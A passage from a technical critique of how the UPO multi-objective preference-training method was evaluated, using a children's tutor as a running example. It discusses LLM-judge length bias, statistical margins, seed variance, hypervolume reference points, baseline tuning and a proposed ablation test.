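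UPO has a separate reward for readability, and the judge's instructions also favour plain answers. Training for readability can therefore raise the judge score even if the answers become no more helpful. When readability was the only auxiliary reward, LLaMA-13B's judge score did not fall. That is only limited evidence that the answers stayed as helpful, because credit for simpler text could have hidden a loss of useful detail.

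The instructions can change the ranking of methods as well as their scores. Badrinath and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with the standard instructions of AlpacaEval, a public benchmark, on prompts from the same datasets. The table gives the win rates of four LLaMA-13B models against the chosen responses.

| Method | UPO's judge instructions | AlpacaEval's instructions |
|---|---|---|
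| DPO | 36.1% | 58.1% |
| UPO with DPO | 45.1% | 48.9% |
| UPO with KTO | 44.4% | 38.8% |
| DRO | 43.9% | 38.3% |

DPO moves from last place to first. UPO with DPO leads plain DPO by nine points under one set of instructions and trails it by nine under the other. Answer length is the likely cause, because DPO's answers on this model were on average more than three times as long as the chosen responses. Across the models in this test, average length and AlpacaEval win rate had a correlation of 0.90. The correlation was above 0.5 even among the UPO and DRO models, whose answers were close in length to the chosen responses.

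Such a correlation doesn't prove bias, since longer answers may contain more useful information. The reversal for DPO is harder to explain that way, but the reversal doesn't show which instructions are right, and UPO's could penalise length too much. Having people compare a few hundred pairs would help to decide. Their judgements may well differ somewhat from the model judge's, since in the A-LoL experiments GPT-4 put DPO 13 points behind A-LoL on helpfulness, while human judges put it only six points behind.

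Dubois and others introduced a length-controlled version of AlpacaEval in 2024. It fits a regression to the judge's choices and estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were the same length. A simpler correction is to compare models separately on pairs where the evaluated model's answer is longer than the other answer and pairs where it is shorter.

For example, suppose a judge picks a tutor's answer 60% of the time when it is the longer one and 40% of the time when it is the shorter one. A tutor that writes the longer answer in 80% of cases wins 56% overall, while an equally good tutor that does so in 20% of cases wins 44%. The 12-point gap disappears when win rates are compared separately for longer and shorter answers.

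Correcting the win rate for length can remove a real benefit. If the readability reward makes the tutor's answers shorter and children find short answers easier to follow, part of the improvement comes from the shorter length. The tutor's developers should report the win rate with and without the correction, along with the average answer length.

They should also ask the judge about one quality at a time. Separate questions about accuracy, completeness and safety require more judging, and the judge's opinion of one quality may still influence its verdict on another. But a change in the accuracy score would be easier to attribute to accuracy. A judge may also favour whichever answer comes first. UPO's test randomised the order, so on average this bias favours neither side. Judging every pair in both orders would also balance the bias, with less noise.

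### Two comparisons, two questions

UPO's gains look much larger against KTO, which had damaged some of the models, than against the starting model. Its average readability reward, for example, was 89% above KTO's but only 4% above the starting model's.

The comparison with KTO is still necessary. Suppose a starting model scores 40, preference training alone scores 50, and preference training with an auxiliary reward scores 45. The combined method improves on the starting model, but adding the auxiliary reward lowers the score by five points. Comparing with preference training alone measures what the auxiliary reward contributes, while comparing with the starting model shows whether the whole training run was worthwhile.

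Zhou and colleagues used another baseline that suits the tutor well, best-of-n. The model writes n answers to a prompt and a program returns the one with the highest reward, so the weights never change. In the running example, the reference model gives the plain answer B 30% of the time, so at least one of four answers is B 76% of the time. This happens to equal the share of B at the optimum for readability alone with α = 2. A trained model that can't match best-of-4 has gained little from its training, though best-of-4 needs four times as much generation for every question, which may be too slow for a busy tutor.

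### Noise from prompts and noise from training

Each model in UPO's main test answered 512 prompts. If a model wins a share p of n comparisons, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n), or 4.3 points for p = 0.44 and n = 512. On LLaMA-13B, UPO won 44.4% and offline PPO trained on preferences alone won 47.3%. Treating the two results as independent samples gives this 2.9-point gap a margin of error of 6.1 points, so the test doesn't show which model is better.

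Comparing the two models on the same prompts gives a tighter estimate, because a prompt that is hard for both no longer adds noise. The margin of error then depends on how often their results differ. If one model wins and the other loses on 30% of prompts, the margin of error on the gap shrinks to 4.7 points, which is still too wide to reliably detect a true gap of 2.9 points. An 80% chance of detecting a gap that size would require about 4,600 prompts without pairing and 2,800 with it. GPT-4 took about an hour to judge 512 answers for Badrinath and colleagues, so judging 2,800 would take between five and six hours per model.

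The evidence for UPO's safety gain is less solid than the printed margins imply. The margins on the 10% most unsafe prompts are about ±5 points per model, which corresponds to about 380 independent observations, but 10% of 512 is only 51 prompts. The calculation apparently counts every safety category of every answer as a separate observation, although an insulting answer is usually toxic as well. If the categories always moved together, the margin would be about ±13 points per model. Averaged over five models, UPO's eight-point improvement over the starting model would then have a margin of about eight points instead of three. The correct margin is somewhere between those two figures, and pairing the prompts would reduce it.

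Evaluating on more prompts can't reduce the noise from training. Two runs of the same method with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the data, produce different models. The margins above describe only how scores would vary across prompts for fixed models.

This affects some of UPO's closest results. Badrinath and colleagues report a statistically significant lead over every other multi-objective method. The smallest lead, over DRO, averages 2.7 points, with a margin of error from prompt noise of about 2.5. As a rough guide to variation between runs, the four UPO runs with different settings on LLaMA-13B had judge scores from 43.0 to 44.8, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. If single runs of both methods vary that much, the margin of error rises to about 2.8 points, slightly more than the lead over DRO. A paired analysis might still show that lead to be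 significant. The lead over KTO is far too large for variation between runs to put it in doubt.

Lee and colleagues report results over five seeds, so we can check whether a single run would have ranked the methods reliably. On a summarisation task, MAESTRO had a front-quality score of 1.478 with a standard deviation of 0.111, and its closest rival, Bone Soups, had 1.470 with a standard deviation of 0.026. (Bone Soups is a relative of Rewarded Soups that trains its separate models on mixtures of the rewards.) With one run each, either method would have been almost equally likely to come out ahead. On harmlessness and helpfulness, MAESTRO scored 10.59 and Bone Soups 9.48. That gap was more than four times the typical variation between single runs, so one run would probably have been enough, but researchers can't know that in advance.

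### Comparing whole sets of trade-offs

A method for training on several objectives produces a set of models, one for each choice of weights. Chen and colleagues define one model as dominating another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Removing the dominated models leaves an empirical Pareto front. Zhou and colleagues compare methods by checking whether one front dominates another. This comparison is easy to interpret but can't rank two methods whose fronts cross.

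Hypervolume reduces a front to a single number, the area (or volume, with more than two objectives) of the outcomes that the front dominates, measured from a reference point that represents poor results. For example, with two objectives scored from 0 to 1, one method might produce two models, at (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), and another a single model at (0.4, 0.4). Measured from (0, 0), each of the first method's models covers a rectangle of area 0.09. The rectangles overlap by 0.01, so the total is 0.17. The second method's balanced model covers 0.4 · 0.4 = 0.16, so the second method scores slightly lower.

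If the reference point moves to (0.1, 0.1), each extreme model is no better than the reference on one objective, so both rectangles have zero area. The balanced model's rectangle has an area of 0.3 · 0.3 = 0.09, so it ranks highest. The choice of reference point therefore determines how badly a model can score on one objective before a good score on another stops counting.

Lee and colleagues state their rule for setting the reference point, which is to take the lowest score on each objective over all methods and weightings, then subtract a tenth of the range. This treats the methods within one comparison alike, but the result depends on which methods are included. In the example, the rule gives a reference point of (0.02, 0.02), and the balanced model beats the two extreme models by 0.144 to 0.134. Adding a useless third method that scores (0, 0) moves the reference point to (−0.09, −0.09)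 and reverses the ranking, so that the extreme models win by 0.34 to 0.24.

The relevant UPO experiment had three objectives: readability, safety and brevity. Badrinath and colleagues report a hypervolume of 0.254 for UPO and 0.174 for DRO on LLaMA-13B, a 46% improvement, but they don't state the reference point, and the percentage means little without it. If the reference point was zero on every objective, a single model scoring 0.63 on all three would have a hypervolume of 0.254, and one scoring 0.56 would have 0.174. The 46% improvement would then correspond to about 13% on each objective. With a reference point of 0.3 on every objective, the first model's hypervolume would be 115% larger than the second's.

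In the same experiment, at least half of the UPO models beat the best DRO model on each objective, and all but one did on readability. This comparison is simpler and more convincing because it doesn't depend on a reference point.

These fronts don't measure helpfulness, so a method could do well on them with short, plain, inoffensive answers that don't help anyone. UPO's second loss on its own came close to this. UPO's main fronts also measured readability on all prompts but safety only on the 10% most unsafe, so a point on the front doesn't show that the model's answers to risky questions are also readable.

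The number of attempts also matters, because a front keeps the best results, including those that were best by luck. The standard error of the readability reward for one UPO model is about 0.025. If ten models were equally readable, the best of them would appear about 0.04 better than it really is, compared with 0.02 for the best of three. A method with more points on its grid of weights therefore gets a larger hypervolume even if its models are no better.

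Other summary numbers also have weaknesses. Lee and colleagues also average the weighted reward each method earns at the requested weights. On the summarisation task, Panacea, which feeds the weights into the network's layers, had the highest average (0.670) but the lowest hypervolume (0.790) of the five methods. It also had the widest gap between the weights it served best and worst. A reader who saw only one of these numbers would misjudge the method.

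A short front isn't always a failure, either. The reward models for harmlessness and helpfulness ranked a pair of answers the same way only 26% of the time, so the two objectives conflicted. For summaries, the two reward models agreed 44% of the time, close to the 50% expected of unrelated scores. With a different reward model for summary quality, MAESTRO's whole front collapsed to one point, and even training separately for every weighting spread the results only slightly. The tutor's makers can measure this agreement on the starting model's answers before training.

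### How much tuning each method received

Badrinath and colleagues did not tune the safety and readability weights for their main results, which avoids one source of unfairness, but it is less clear whether the rest of the comparison was fair. The KTO, DPO and preference-only PPO models came already trained and tuned from the KTO project. The team trained UPO and the other multi-objective methods itself, and gave MODPO, A-LoL and DRO some tuning, but it does not report how many settings it tried for each method. DRO is sensitive to the scale of its rewards (see the section on instability). Part of UPO's lead in hypervolume may therefore reflect how well the rewards suited DRO's default settings.

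Lee and colleagues are more explicit about how they tuned their baselines. They rebuilt two rival methods for which they had no usable code and tried three learning rates for each. For one of them, MO-ODPO, they also varied two other settings, so a full grid would have 18 combinations. They chose the settings on validation prompts separate from the final test prompts. MO-ODPO's front stayed collapsed despite this tuning. They attribute this to their smaller model and training setup, and do not claim that the method itself fails.

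They also left out an optional step of Bone Soups because its published code tunes on data that overlaps with the training set. They set Bone Soups' main setting to 0.7 because the recommended 0.6 gave a collapsed front in their tests. Finally, they trained MAESTRO and Bone Soups at three learning rates each, and MAESTRO had the better front every time. This check takes little compute and is persuasive because it shows that the ranking doesn't depend on one lucky learning rate.

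### A test for the tutor

The makers could find out what the readability reward contributes by training four versions of the tutor from the same starting model.

| Version | Loss | What it adds to the version above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preference loss only | |
| 2 | Preference loss plus imitation with equal weights | Imitation |
| 3 | The same, with shuffled reward weights | Uneven weights and any push towards short answers |
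| 4 | The same, with the true reward weights | Information about readability beyond length |

For version 3, the trainer computes the real weights and then shuffles them among stored answers of similar length. If short answers tend to be more readable, they still get larger weights on average, so training favors brevity about equally in versions 3 and 4. But the weights in version 3 no longer depend on how readable an answer is for its length. This is a stricter control than the random rewards that Badrinath and colleagues tried, which also removed the link with length. The loss should treat length the same way in all versions.

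Each version gets the same number of tuning runs, say six. The developers pick its best setting on validation prompts using a rule they wrote down beforehand, such as the highest readability among settings whose accuracy is within two points of version 1. They then train the chosen setting with five new seeds and test it on 2,000 previously unused prompts. If paired results differ on 30% of prompts and the standard deviation between runs is one point, they can detect differences of about three points.

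The test should record accuracy, completeness, safety and length separately, and include the starting model and best-of-4 as further baselines. It should measure readability with both the formula and the comprehension questions for children. For safety, the makers would use a held-out classifier and human raters who don't know which version wrote which answer. If they also compare several reward weights, they should test every version with the same number of weights and measure hypervolume from the lowest scores they would accept in a finished product.

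This plan takes 44 training runs. Badrinath and colleagues needed 18 hours to train LLaMA-7B on eight A100 processors, and at that rate the plan would take 33 days. If that is too long, the developers should test fewer settings for every version before they cut the number of seeds. Testing fewer settings may leave all four versions somewhat below their best, but with a single seed the developers couldn't tell a small effect from noise.

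If version 2 does as well as version 4, the makers can drop the reward and train by imitation alone. If version 3 does as well as version 4, the benefit came from the uneven weights or from brevity, and a simple length penalty is worth trying. If version 4 scores best on the readability formula but children understand its answers no better, the training worked, but the makers need a better measure of readability.
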